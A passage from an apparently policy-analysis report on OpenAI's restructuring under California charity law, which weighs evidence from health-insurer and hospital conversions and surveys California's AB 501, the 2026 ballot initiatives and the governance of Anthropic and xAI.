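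If the attorney general sues the foundation under consumer law, any penalty the foundation pays would come out of assets the attorney general is supposed to protect for the public. A judge could avoid this by making the company pay, since the company ran the tests. Keeping the foundation in the case would still be useful because a court order could bind the board that appoints the company's directors.

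Bonta could still bring a charity claim later. The memorandum reserved his rights, and the Unfair Competition Law can apply to business practices that break other laws. If the documents show that directors put revenue ahead of safety, he would have the evidence he seems to lack now.

On the day Bonta sued, OpenAI announced a voluntary programme of outside checks. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will evaluate OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The programme has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These assessors know far more about AI than a typical hospital monitor or state lawyer would. But OpenAI chose them and can presumably end the arrangement, whereas a monitor under a court order would answer to the judge and the state. A court could order OpenAI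 to keep expert assessors and have them report to Bonta's office as well.

### What a share sale would trigger

In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork that could lead to a public sale of its shares (Associated Press, *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company*, 2026). By September, the press expected the sale in 2027 or sooner.

Selling ordinary shares to the public would not by itself require OpenAI to notify California, because such a sale does not trigger the memorandum's 21-day rule. If OpenAI issued new shares equal to 10% of those outstanding, a 26% stake would shrink to about 23.6%, but this would not affect the Class N shares that give the foundation control.

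Other terms could apply, depending on the details of the sale. If underwriters wanted public investors to elect even one director, the foundation would have to agree in writing. The state would probably also be entitled to notice, because the change would weaken the foundation's sole right to appoint directors.

Not For Private Gain calls on the foundation to publish any approvals it gives and on OpenAI to confirm that the safety committee's contract will survive the sale. These requests are modest, since investors will need to know about both anyway. A committee that can stop a product launch is a risk to their money.

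Economic Security California, part of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, called on Bonta to revisit the memorandum before any public sale of shares and check whether the foundation's governance protects its assets. Its director, Teri Olle, argued in a press release from the Economic Security Project that the unresolved questions were "a potential liability for all current and future OpenAI investors". The memorandum doesn't let Bonta rewrite its terms alone, but he has the most bargaining power before the sale, when an open dispute with California could put off investors. He would lose much of that power afterward, because a new restriction might lower the price of shares the public already owned.

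A separate proposal could reduce the foundation's stake more directly. OpenAI has suggested that several AI companies each give the federal government 5% of their shares, but it has not said whether its own shares would be new or existing. Issuing new shares would dilute the stakes of all its owners. If the foundation instead gave existing shares from a 26% stake, it would lose almost a fifth of its holding, worth about $43 billion at the $852 billion valuation, and other shareholders would lose nothing.

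That gift would be far below the 75% of assets that triggers California's general notice rule, and it would not trigger the 21-day rule either. Bonta could still challenge it as a misuse of charitable assets, but he might learn of it only through news reports.

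## Measuring what conversions did to prices, coverage and care

Regulators in Kansas, Washington and North Carolina expected conversions to raise premiums, and North Carolina's consultants also forecast that thousands more people would be uninsured. Those deals never closed, so nobody can check the forecasts directly. But many other conversions went ahead, and economists have compared outcomes in places that had them with outcomes in places that didn't.

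Economic theory does not clearly predict how a conversion will affect prices or coverage. A nonprofit that cares how many people it serves will tend to charge less, or cover more people, than a company that cares only about profit. But a for-profit may operate at lower cost, so it could keep prices the same and still earn more. In *Nonprofit conversion*, Marsteller, Bovbjerg and Nichols (1998) built an economic framework for judging what nonprofit hospitals and health plans contribute, and analysed what states could do about conversions. By then about half the states had passed conversion laws, with little evidence to guide them. David Cutler and Jill Horwitz, who counted 330 hospital conversions between 1970 and 1995, found "almost no empirical research" on their causes or effects.

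### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Organisations that convert usually differ from others beforehand. Sloan (2002), in *Hospital Ownership Conversions*, reviewed research showing that hospitals mostly converted because they were in financial trouble or expected to be. Many could not win contracts from managed care plans on their own, and some might have closed without a sale. An earlier wave of conversions, from 1983 to 1985, followed a change in how Medicare paid hospitals, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *A Statistical Analysis of the Impact of Nonprofit Hospital Conversions* (2001). A researcher who ignored the payment change could easily attribute its effects to the new owners.

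Studies of insurer conversions have the same problem. Lieber (2017), in *Does Health Insurance Coverage Fall when Nonprofit Insurers Become For-Profits?*, found that states whose Blue Cross plans converted had been losing private coverage relative to other states in the years before the conversions.

The usual remedy is difference-in-differences. Suppose premiums rise 30% in states with a conversion and 22% in states without one over the same years. The method attributes the extra 8 percentage points to the conversion. This is right only if premiums in the two groups would otherwise have risen at the same rate, so the result depends heavily on the choice of comparison group. Some researchers match each converting hospital with similar ones that did not convert. Sloan also looked at hospitals that went from for-profit to nonprofit, since an effect of the profit motive should reverse in those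 cases. For insurers, the most useful comparison is with places where a Blue Cross plan tried to convert and failed.

### Premiums

An early review, *The Impact of Blue Cross Conversions* (Hall and Conover, 2003), found little evidence that converted plans had raised premiums faster than medical costs or become much stricter about whom they insured. Doctors and hospitals saw the biggest change, because converted plans pressed them for deeper discounts. However, most of the Blue Cross conversions in Lieber's list date from 2001 to 2003, so their effects had little time to appear before the review was published.

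*Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?* (Dafny, 2019) used data on employers' health plans from 1997 to 2009 to study Blue Cross conversions in 11 states, covering 28 local markets. Premiums did not clearly change on average, but where the converting plan had a large market share, both the plan and its rivals charged more afterwards.

Estimates of this increase vary. A 2012 version of the study by Dafny and Subramaniam Ramanarayanan, as quoted on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, put the rise at about 13% where the plan's share had been above 20% and at roughly zero where it had been lower. The online appendix to Dafny's final paper, which uses a broader sample of 47 states, shows an increase of 18 points on a premium index that averaged about 190, or 9.5%. In separate estimates for each group, premiums rose by about 15% at the converted plans and 10% at their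 rivals.

The timing is consistent with conversions raising premiums. Premiums in these markets did not clearly diverge before the conversion, but were about 10 points higher a year after it and 23 points higher from the third year on. Leaving out any one of the 11 states hardly changes the result. The result applies only to plans in which the insurer pays the claims. Where employers paid claims themselves and hired an insurer to run the plan, the increase was small and could be due to chance.

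Dafny concludes that for-profit insurers are more likely than nonprofits to use market power when they have it. Higher quality could also explain higher prices, so she estimated how attractive employees found each plan after allowing for its price and features, and found no sign that converted plans had improved. Her evidence on rivals is harder to interpret because their medical loss ratio, the share of premiums an insurer spends on care, rose by about 3.4 percentage points after conversions. Converted plans may have been shedding sicker customers, who then joined other insurers. If so, rivals were covering higher costs, not simply following a dominant company's prices.

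Another result in the appendix limits what the study can show about charities. Dafny separated conversions by the insurer's previous legal form. Premiums rose by about 12 points when mutual insurers became for-profits, while the estimate for nonprofits that became for-profits is a fall of 14 points, which is too uncertain to rely on. Mutuals dominate the study because Anthem, which was a mutual until late 2001, ran the Blue Cross plans in eight of the 11 states. In Colorado, for example, the charity had been paid when Anthem bought the plan in 1999, before the conversion in the study. The study is therefore good evidence about insurers with large market shares, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a charity gives up its business.

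Still, the finding on market share supports regulators' concerns about dominant plans, such as Kreidler's about Premera in eastern Washington. CareFirst's share of the Maryland market was more than twice Dafny's 20% dividing line. Nancy Beaulieu of Harvard Business School studied the proposed CareFirst conversion and found that the company had substantial market power in some segments and was unlikely to save money by getting bigger. She also found that quality of care appeared lower in the kinds of plans that usually bought converting insurers.

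### Coverage

Studies of coverage offer less support for regulators' fears. *The impact of Blue Cross conversions on health spending and the uninsured* (Conover, Hall and Ostermann, 2005) examined conversions by Anthem and WellPoint and, according to Lieber, found no strong evidence of a change in coverage. Lieber also reports that a 2004 study of HMOs found no effect on premiums, profits or patients' use of care. He argues that such studies looked for an immediate jump, but that insurance markets can take years to adjust.

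Lieber used about two million responses to a federal household survey from people aged 22 to 64, covering 1987 to 2008. He compared 16 states where Blue Cross plans converted with the other states, and measured whether the trend in coverage changed after conversion. Five years later, private coverage was 2.4 percentage points higher than he would have expected without conversion. Coverage of any kind was 1.4 points higher, or about a million more insured people. Part of the gain in private coverage reflects the end of an earlier decline, which his method assumes would otherwise have continued.

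The gains were uneven:

| Group | Change in private coverage after five years | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Household income under $25,000 | +2.8 points | Possibly |
| Non-white people | +4.7 points | Very unlikely |
| People without a work-limiting disability | +2.0 points | Very unlikely |
| People with a work-limiting disability | +0.7 points | Yes |
| Excellent or very good health | +1.7 points | Unlikely |
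| Fair or poor health | +0.1 points | Yes |

Lieber suspects that converted plans attracted healthier customers while doing less for sick ones. In support of this, coverage through small employers rose by 3.1 percentage points in states without community rating laws but didn't rise in states with them. The evidence is only suggestive, because the samples of sick and disabled people are small and the differences between groups could be due to chance. Lieber can't rule out that coverage among people with disabilities fell by as much as 1.5 percentage points. Blue Cross plans had received tax breaks to insure these people, so a regulator could care more about a small loss among them than a larger gain among healthy people.

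Blue Cross plans might have chosen to convert where they expected coverage to grow anyway. To test this, Lieber looked at seven states and the District of Columbia, where attempts to convert had failed. He estimated that coverage there fell by 0.3 points, which could be chance. He argues that these places make a fair comparison because regulators rejected the conversions for reasons unrelated to coverage trends, such as executives' bonuses and the value of the charity's assets.

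That comparison has two weaknesses. Kansas and Washington rejected conversions partly because they expected premiums to rise, so conditions in their insurance markets did affect the decisions. Lieber also dates the failed conversions between 2004 and 2007, but his data end in 2008, so none of the places has five full years of results after the failure. His five-year estimate for them therefore partly extends a shorter trend.

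Lieber's findings are compatible with Dafny's. She measured premiums in employers' plans and found that they rose where one insurer was dominant, while he measured coverage across whole states. A converted plan could charge established employers more and still compete hard for healthy people without insurance. Their results differ on Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. Dafny found that enrolment rose by 1.2 percentage points after conversions, while Lieber found almost no change. Her figures appear to cover everyone under 65, but his leave out children, who make up a large part of Medicaid.

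### Hospitals

The most consistent finding about hospitals is that their finances improved after conversion. Sloan describes case studies of 16 hospitals that changed ownership between 1993 and 1996. All but one became financially stronger. They cut staff, bought supplies more cheaply and combined services. Some of the improvement may have come at public expense. Cutler and Horwitz studied large hospitals in Wichita and Denver and found that the for-profit owners were skilled at getting more money from public programmes.

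Buyers may also have paid too little. Sloan and Christopher Conover calculated the returns on hospital purchases since the early 1980s. When a hospital became for-profit, the buyer's average return was well above its cost of capital, the return investors would normally require for the risk. At a fair price, the two should have been close. An earlier study of North and South Carolina found a smaller gap, but it followed the hospitals for less time and relied more on forecasts. Neither study could fully account for promises that cost the buyer money, such as keeping an unprofitable ward open, so some of the apparent discount may have compensated buyers for those promises.

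The evidence on how conversions affected patients' health is mixed. Sloan analysed hospital records from 1988 to 1996 and found that deaths in hospital did not increase after a conversion to for-profit ownership, but pneumonia complications did. Other research he reviewed found more deaths after patients went home. Both results could be right, because when a hospital discharges patients early, some die after they leave and its records don't include those deaths.

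A more favourable study by Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2014, compared Medicare patients at 237 converting hospitals with those at 631 similar hospitals that did not convert. HealthDay's *Hospital Conversion to For-Profit Status Ups Financial Margins* (2014) reported that converting hospitals improved their margins, with no difference in death rates or in how often they followed recommended care. The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* quoted the paper's conclusion that the share of poor or minority patients did not change either.

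Jha told the Harvard Gazette (2014) that focusing on ownership is "a distraction" if the goal is better hospital care. His view is fair for the outcomes the study measured. But Medicare patients already have insurance, so the study can't show whether hospitals turned away uninsured patients. Matching can account only for differences recorded in the data. And an average across 237 hospitals can hide a few very bad cases, such as Steward's.

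Research on charity care has found little change after conversions. The Catholic Health Association describes a study by Gary Young and colleagues of 17 California hospitals acquired between 1980 and 1992. The hospitals provided about as much unpaid care after the sale as before, with no statistically detectable difference. With such a small sample, the study could have missed a moderate cut. In Sloan's larger dataset, converted hospitals were no less likely to admit uninsured or Medicaid patients, though admissions data would not show whether hospitals pursued those patients harder for payment.

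Much of what happens after a sale may come from joining a large system, whoever owns it. In the 16 case studies, becoming part of a chain generally mattered more than the change in legal form. *Mission vs. Margin* (Schulte, Staiger and colleagues, 2025) supports this with data on US hospitals from 2009 to 2022. Hospitals cut operating costs and jobs after either a Catholic or a non-Catholic system bought them. Hospitals bought by non-Catholic systems became 3.45 percentage points less likely to run an obstetrics unit, compared with hospitals that nobody bought. Hospitals bought by Catholic systems became more likely to offer charity care. Researchers who studied only sales to for-profit chains could mistake the ordinary effects of a takeover for effects of the profit motive.

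Other recent studies compare for-profit and nonprofit hospitals without following any through a conversion. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals said staffing levels were unsafe, against 54% at nonprofits. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* found that heart attack patients at for-profit hospitals were slightly less likely to die during their first stay, 6.26% against 6.53%, but had more unplanned readmissions within 30 days. These gaps may reflect where for-profit companies choose to run hospitals and which patients they treat.

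The best evidence of harm from insurer conversions is higher premiums in markets the insurers dominated. For hospital conversions, it is worse outcomes in some of the older studies. Many hospitals had to find a buyer or risk closing, whereas CareFirst was profitable and growing when it applied to convert. Refusing a strong insurer's conversion is therefore usually less risky for the public than refusing a failing hospital's.

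### Whether grants made up for the harm

If a conversion does more damage than the foundation's grants repair, the public is worse off, even if the grants are worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If service does not get worse, the grants are a clear gain. Consumer Reports' *Conversions 101* says the two California foundations created from Blue Cross together give more than $200 million a year. But Dafny's data start in 1997, too late to measure what that conversion did to premiums in the state.

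If a dominant plan and its rivals collect $2 billion a year in premiums from employers, a 9.5% increase would cost those employers and their workers $190 million a year. A foundation that gave away 5% of its assets each year would need $3.8 billion to give away that much, more than the California Endowment had around 2008. If premiums totaled $1 billion, the foundation would need $1.9 billion.

Dafny's result on mutuals makes the comparison even harder. When a mutual converts, the proceeds normally go to its policyholders, as they would have in Kansas. The conversions most clearly followed by premium increases therefore often produced no new money for a foundation. Some of those states had foundations from an earlier sale or settlement, but that money compensated for the charity's assets, not for premium increases years later.

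Grants may also miss the people who lost out. An employer paying higher premiums gets nothing from a grant to a clinic, though someone whom insurers now avoid might benefit. Consumer Reports (2013) cites a study by Consumers Union, its parent organisation, of ten California hospitals that converted between 1993 and 1998. It argues that foundations are supposed to replace lost services but may not do so in practice. Consumers Union campaigned for stricter conversion laws, and ten hospitals in one state can't establish a national pattern. To settle the question, researchers would need to track a community's losses alongside its foundation's grants, and count who bore the losses and who benefited from the grants.

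### Whether oversight itself helped

Dafny and Lieber come closest to testing the effects of regulators' decisions, because both compare completed conversions with failed ones. Taken at face value, their results suggest that refusing a conversion prevented premium increases where the plan was dominant, but also prevented some growth in coverage. They don't show whether approval after a careful review works better than approval after a quick one. Lieber found no clear difference in coverage growth between slower and faster conversions, but a failed merger or a lawsuit can delay a conversion as easily as a thorough review can.

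Hospital case studies provide some evidence on sale conditions. Sloan describes research on three teaching hospitals sold to for-profit chains under contracts that reserved specific resources for teaching and charity care. Teaching did not suffer. The contracts may have helped, but outside subsidies also paid for much of the training, and all three hospitals were doing well financially. The researchers warned that this could change if money ran short, as it later did at Steward.

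None of these studies compares states with conversion statutes to states without them. Legislatures passed their laws in different years, so researchers could compare sale prices, charity care and how often promises were kept before and after each law. That comparison would have a selection problem, because states often legislated after a controversial deal and may already have been unusual. A strict law might also discourage the worst buyers from applying, and a study of only completed conversions would miss that benefit.

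## How far the health care precedents fit AI developers

### The argument from Blue Cross

The main precedent for OpenAI's critics was the conversion of Blue Cross of California, which endowed two independent foundations. In San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the coalition now called EyesOnOpenAI asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to follow that precedent for AI.

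The petitioners started from OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation, which "irrevocably dedicated" its property to its charitable purpose. By 2019 that property included a research team and software as well as donations. They argued that the nonprofit's directors could no longer protect it. Their main evidence was what happened after the board fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. Microsoft and OpenAI's staff, who both had money at stake, threatened to leave or withdraw support. Altman came back, and the directors who had opposed him resigned.

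The petitioners therefore wanted more than a fair price. They asked Bonta to stop the restructuring, commission a forensic accounting and transfer everything to charities independent of OpenAI. They wanted the valuation to include the nonprofit's right to control the company and to total at least $97.4 billion, the amount Musk had bid.

Public Citizen made a similar argument in a series of letters to Bonta that began in January 2024. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, wanted whoever took control of OpenAI to pay a premium to an entirely separate nonprofit, according to The Markup. By September 2025, Public Citizen was asking the states to dissolve OpenAI's nonprofit and give new charities both its shares and its controlling interest. If they would not, it wanted the shares to go to independent charities. Weissman worried that the company would answer to the nonprofit and almost nobody else,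 while in practice the nonprofit followed the company. Ordinary shareholders would then have little power to correct either.

### The argument for keeping control

*Not For Private Gain*, an open letter from April 2025, argued that a payment would not serve OpenAI's purpose, which concerns how AGI is developed. It compared OpenAI's plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart, and former OpenAI employees.

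They also had a legal reason. State attorneys general supervise charities, so they could supervise OpenAI's company only through the nonprofit that controlled it. If the nonprofit gave up control, only shareholders could sue over how the company balanced profit against its mission, and they would usually want more profit.

### OpenAI's answer

In their letter of 15 May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers dismissed the Blue Cross comparison because the nonprofit was keeping control. They compared OpenAI instead to Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation controls the company that develops the Firefox browser.

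The lawyers argued that OpenAI needed the new structure to compete. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier. Musk had raised over $12 billion for his AI company, xAI, while Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion in 2025 and Google $75 billion. If OpenAI could not offer investors ordinary shares, the lawyers wrote, companies with no charitable purpose might build AGI instead.

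The letter also listed the people OpenAI had recruited to advise on its charitable work. Although OpenAI rejected the Blue Cross precedent, one of these advisers, Robert Ross, had run the California Endowment, the larger of the two foundations that Blue Cross paid for. Daniel Zingale, who convened the group, had been a senior vice president there and had also led the state department that regulates health plans.

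The competition argument is serious, because control of a company that has fallen far behind protects nobody. But the argument only supports changing the financial terms. The recapitalization went ahead with the nonprofit still choosing the company's directors, which suggests that the earlier plan to end the nonprofit's control was unnecessary. *Not For Private Gain* also argued that OpenAI's success helps humanity only if OpenAI behaves better than its competitors would, and that OpenAI's duty to the public was the best reason to expect it to.

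### Why the two remedies conflict

The petitioners wanted the valuation to include control, which treats control as something the nonprofit could sell. *Not For Private Gain* said no price would be enough. The two positions still differed after OpenAI changed its plan in May 2025. Fred Blackwell, who heads the San Francisco Foundation, said in a statement quoted in the foundation's *News Round-Up* that the assets should go to a trust "completely separate from any for-profit interests". Such a trust could not also choose an AI company's directors.

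Public Citizen's first choice avoids the conflict by giving the controlling interest to a new charity. That charity would become OpenAI's parent and face the same pressure from staff and investors that defeated the board in 2023. New directors might resist it better, but the Blue Cross cases offer no evidence either way, because the California foundations were set up to make grants and never had to run WellPoint.

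A regulator could also split the assets. One nonprofit, with directors who have no role at the company, would hold the special shares that carry control. A separate charity would hold the ordinary shares and make the grants. This would give both groups most of what they wanted, but it could make it easier for other shareholders to remove the company's directors. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) reports that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of them in any 12 months. As long as the foundation owns 26% of the shares, removing a director against its wishes would take about nine tenths of the other votes. A controlling nonprofit with no ordinary shares would lose that protection unless the grantmaking charity voted with it.

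Despite their differences, the two groups helped organise an open letter in August 2025 that asked OpenAI for more transparency and was signed by more than 100 people and organisations, according to Encode (2025). *Not For Private Gain* called the final deal contrary to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first plan. EyesOnOpenAI, however, thought the main problem had not changed. Orson Aguilar, one of its members, said in LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* that the nonprofit was still under the influence of the company it was supposed to oversee.

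### Where the comparison holds

Some health care rules work for an AI developer as they stand, while others assume a local service with a predictable value.

| | Health care rule | For an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The charity's full value stays with its purpose | Carries over, but money is a poor substitute for control |
| Beneficiaries | The attorney general represents them, and officials hold a hearing where they live | Representation carries over; the local hearing needs to change |
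| Replacing the service | The buyer must keep essential services open | Needs to change, because the power to restrain the company matters more than its products |
| Value | An independent valuation settles the price before closing | Needs to change, with a second valuation later |
| Expertise | Officials hire consultants to forecast the effects | Needs to change, because AI risks are harder to forecast |
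| Relocation | None needed, since a hospital can't leave | Fails |

OpenAI's charitable purpose is easier to establish than that of many Blue Cross plans, because nobody seriously disputes that it was founded as a charity. The Texas court thought it important that the state's Blue Cross plan had never received a donation, whereas OpenAI raised $130.5 million from donors, according to *Not For Private Gain*.

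OpenAI's purpose has changed, however. Its 2015 certificate committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", meaning to release the technology for anyone to use. In 2020 the board replaced this with the present aim of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The petitioners called the change an illegal diversion of assets given for the earlier purpose, while accepting that open release has dangers. A regulator who enforced the old wording rigidly might push OpenAI to publish a model that could help someone build a weapon. The words "when applicable" allow a more sensible reading but also make the old promise hard to enforce.

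A hospital serves a town, so officials can hold a meeting there and ask residents what they stand to lose. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, and most people have no vote in California or Delaware. No hearing could represent them, but officials could invite written evidence from anywhere and publish it.

The states also have their own interests. Bonta secured a promise that OpenAI would stay in California, and LAist noted that the AI boom had brought large sums into the state's budget. Keeping the company there helps Californians but does little for a beneficiary in Kenya. New York had a much stronger conflict of interest when it took 95% of the proceeds from Empire Blue Cross, but any state that wants to keep a large employer has a reason to be lenient with it.

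If a town's only emergency room closes, patients may have nowhere else to go. ChatGPT customers can switch to another company's product, so a condition requiring OpenAI to keep its services running would protect very little.

A leading AI developer with a legal duty to the public is much harder to replace. *Not For Private Gain* argued that no amount of money could now buy a charity the same influence over AGI. That may be slightly too strong, because on paper OpenAI's nonprofit could have afforded a competitor. OpenAI's letter cited a report that xAI was seeking investment at a $120 billion valuation, and five months later the nonprofit received a stake worth $130 billion. But to buy xAI, it would have had to turn its shares into cash and persuade Musk to sell, so the signatories were right in practice.

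**Value.** WellPoint's share price was public, but the petitioners in OpenAI's case had to piece together the nonprofit's rights from press reports. These suggested that Microsoft would take 75% of profits until it recovered its $13 billion investment, then 49% until it reached a cap of about $92 billion, and that the nonprofit would get 2% in the meantime. OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, so it had no profits to divide.

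The offer to the nonprofit seems to have improved during the review. In January 2025 the press reported that the nonprofit might receive about $30 billion, which *Not For Private Gain* put at 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. It ended up with 26%. A 26% share was worth about $41 billion at the October 2024 valuation of $157 billion and $130 billion a year later, so if a regulator had insisted on cash in 2024, the charity would have received far less money.

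Shares and a second valuation each address much of that problem. In May 2026 the coalition asked Bonta for an independent valuation before OpenAI sells shares to the public, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). OpenAI's warrant to its foundation has a drawback that health foundations did not face. It pays only if the share price rises more than tenfold, so the foundation, which can halt an unsafe release, also has a financial reason to hurry releases. That is a good argument for giving such warrants to a separate charity with no say over releases.

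Insurance commissioners already had staff who understood premiums and reserves, and Kansas could pay accountants to estimate how much rates would rise. An attorney general's charity lawyers know how to test a conflict of interest or a valuation, and those skills apply fully to AI developers. The lawyers are less able to judge whether a new board structure makes a dangerous AI release more likely.

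Billing the company for outside experts solves part of this problem, and California's memorandum allows it for some deals. But accountants forecasting premiums had years of claims data. AI experts have no comparable record of what happens when a developer's ownership changes, and many of the best qualified have worked for OpenAI or its competitors. A regulator should probably rely less on forecasts and more on conditions it can check, such as who sits on the safety committee and what information that committee receives.

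Hospitals are tied to their locations, and Blue Cross plans held licences for specific territories, but an AI developer can move its staff, software and legal home to another state. In 2025, OpenAI's lawyers described xAI as a Nevada company with its headquarters in Texas.

The petitioners argued that California has the closest relationship to the assets OpenAI already held because the charity built them up there, whatever Delaware law says about the board's internal affairs. That claim should still hold if OpenAI left the state, but it would be harder to enforce against a company with no California offices. OpenAI's promise to give notice before moving its headquarters is therefore useful, though it doesn't give California the right to refuse the move.

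Federal law could weaken state oversight more than a developer's move to another state could. Public Citizen complained that OpenAI had proposed in 2025 that Congress or the administration override state AI regulation. Such a law could block new state rules on AI models, but it would be less likely to affect a charity's general duty to use its assets for its purpose.

### Anthropic and xAI

Charity law applies to OpenAI because it began as a charity, so it does not apply to competitors that build similar systems but were never charities. Anthropic, founded in 2021, has always been a for-profit company. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and section 362 of the state's corporation law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated public benefit.

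Outsiders can do little if directors get the balance wrong. Under section 365, directors have no duty to the public merely because the company has a public benefit purpose, and under section 367, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balancing. The petitioners cited these sections to explain why turning OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation would not replace a charity's control. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers, but that remedy is far too drastic for most disputes about a company's mission.

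Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors through a special class of shares. This power resembles the OpenAI Foundation's, but Anthropic's founders and investors created the trust by agreement, without moving a charity's assets into it. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent, and no conversion statute would require notice, a valuation or a payment if they did. A state might try to supervise the trustees by arguing that the trust's purpose is charitable. If a court agreed, the state could review how the trustees use their powers, but there would be no earlier charity to compensate.

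xAI has even less for a charity regulator to review. It began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and gave up that status in 2024. No charity was owed anything, so there were no proceeds to protect. The change also attracted little notice. OpenAI's lawyers were still calling xAI a public benefit corporation in May 2025, in a letter to a state attorney general.

States can still apply laws that cover any business, including the consumer and nuisance laws that California is using against OpenAI. An attorney general could ask whether Anthropic or xAI misled customers or investors with a promise about safety or public benefit, but could not demand payment from either company for abandoning the promise.

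OpenAI can fairly say that charity oversight puts it at a disadvantage to developers that were never charities, but it accepted that disadvantage when it took donations and a tax exemption on the basis of its mission. The more serious problem is that those other developers' models can be just as dangerous to the public. Charity law can protect OpenAI's mission, but it can't serve as a general system of AI safety regulation.

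### California's AB 501

The first attempt at a conversion law for AI developers lasted less than two weeks. Assemblymember Diane Papan filed the text on 24 March 2025 as part of AB 501. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025), the bill covered "startup venture capital nonprofits" with at least $100 million in combined revenue over any five years, without naming OpenAI. OpenAI's nonprofit would probably have qualified based on the donations it had received. The bill would have barred these nonprofits from becoming businesses or selling assets worth more than $100 million in total.

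Supporters included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. *New Bill AB 501 to Prevent OpenAI’s Non-profit Conversion*, a post collecting signatures for an open letter, presented the bill as a way to hold nonprofits to their charter commitments.

On 3 April Papan replaced the bill's whole text with provisions on aircraft liens, and Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025) called this the end of the effort. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, wrote that Papan's office had confirmed the change was deliberate. His *Bill that would have blocked OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit* offered only rumour about the reason.

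AB 501 was much blunter than the health care statutes, because it would have banned even a fair deal. It also might not have covered the deal OpenAI eventually made, since the company's lawyers could have argued that the nonprofit had neither converted nor sold anything.

### The ballot measures

Later that year, campaigners tried to bypass the legislature with a ballot initiative. Poornima Ramarao filed it on 1 December 2025, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity sponsored it. The first version covered research charities with more than $1 billion in assets. It would have set up a board that included a Nobel laureate and had the power to reverse conversions dating back to January 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)*.

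The amended text that Ramarao (2026), in *California Charitable Fraud Prevention Act*, submitted in January dealt directly with gaps the OpenAI case had exposed:

- Conversion: the term included creating a structure in which a nonprofit keeps control of a for-profit, so OpenAI could not have argued that its deal didn't count.
- Control: a nonprofit's power over a company would be a charitable asset in its own right, and giving it up without safeguards would count as waste.
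- Agreements: promises made to the attorney general in connection with a conversion would have the force of law.
- Independence: nobody who had served on the company's board in the previous three years could count as an independent director of the nonprofit. Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors would have failed this test.
- Location: the measure defined a connection to California broadly enough to include an organisation with 100 employees or $10 million of yearly revenue in the state, wherever its headquarters were.

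Five elected state officials would have appointed a seven-member board, mainly from a list of experts drawn up by academics, AI safety groups and nonprofit lawyers. This was a reasonable way to make up for the attorney general's lack of technical staff.

But the board's powers went well beyond charity law. Companies covered by the measure would have needed the board's approval before materially expanding the capabilities of advanced AI, according to the official summary in the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026). The measure also defined "safety and security" to include economic inequality, privacy, the environment and national security, so almost any business decision could fall under it. OpenAI would have needed permission to improve its models while Anthropic, Google and xAI would not have, which could have moved AI development to companies without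 a charitable mission. The state's analysts expected the new oversight to cost millions to tens of millions of dollars a year, and possibly the low hundreds of millions, with fees and penalties covering most of it.

Ramarao needed 546,651 signatures by 3 August 2026. At the 2024 average of $15.08 per required signature, collecting them would have cost about $8.2 million. The campaign's website asked wealthy people, including Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, for money (Ballotpedia, 2025). Both ran competitors of OpenAI, so their support would have made the measure easy to attack as a business rival's project. On 14 August a state elections official declared that the campaign had not filed enough signatures for the measure, which had the tracking number 2009 (Hackeling, 2026, *Failure of 2009, Related to Charitable Assets*).

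Another Californian, Alexander Oldham, filed two initiatives on the same day as Ramarao. One would have created a commission to license AI companies and approve or reject expansions of their capabilities. The other would have created a commission to set standards for companies' public benefit plans and ensure that they used their assets for the promised benefit (Ballotpedia, *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*). Oldham withdrew a measure on large AI companies in February 2026 (Hackeling, 2026, *Withdrawal of 2011, Related to Artificial Intelligence Worker Protection*).

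Oldham's public benefit proposal was more promising than Ramarao's in one respect, because it started from what a company promises instead of whether it used to be a charity. Such a law could cover Anthropic. But it would give companies a reason to promise less, and any company that could drop its public benefit status as easily as xAI did might escape the law. Legislators could limit this by requiring notice and a public explanation before a large AI developer gives up that status or weakens a body like Anthropic's trust. This would be much less burdensome than a hospital-style review and would at least let officials and investors respond before the change took effect.
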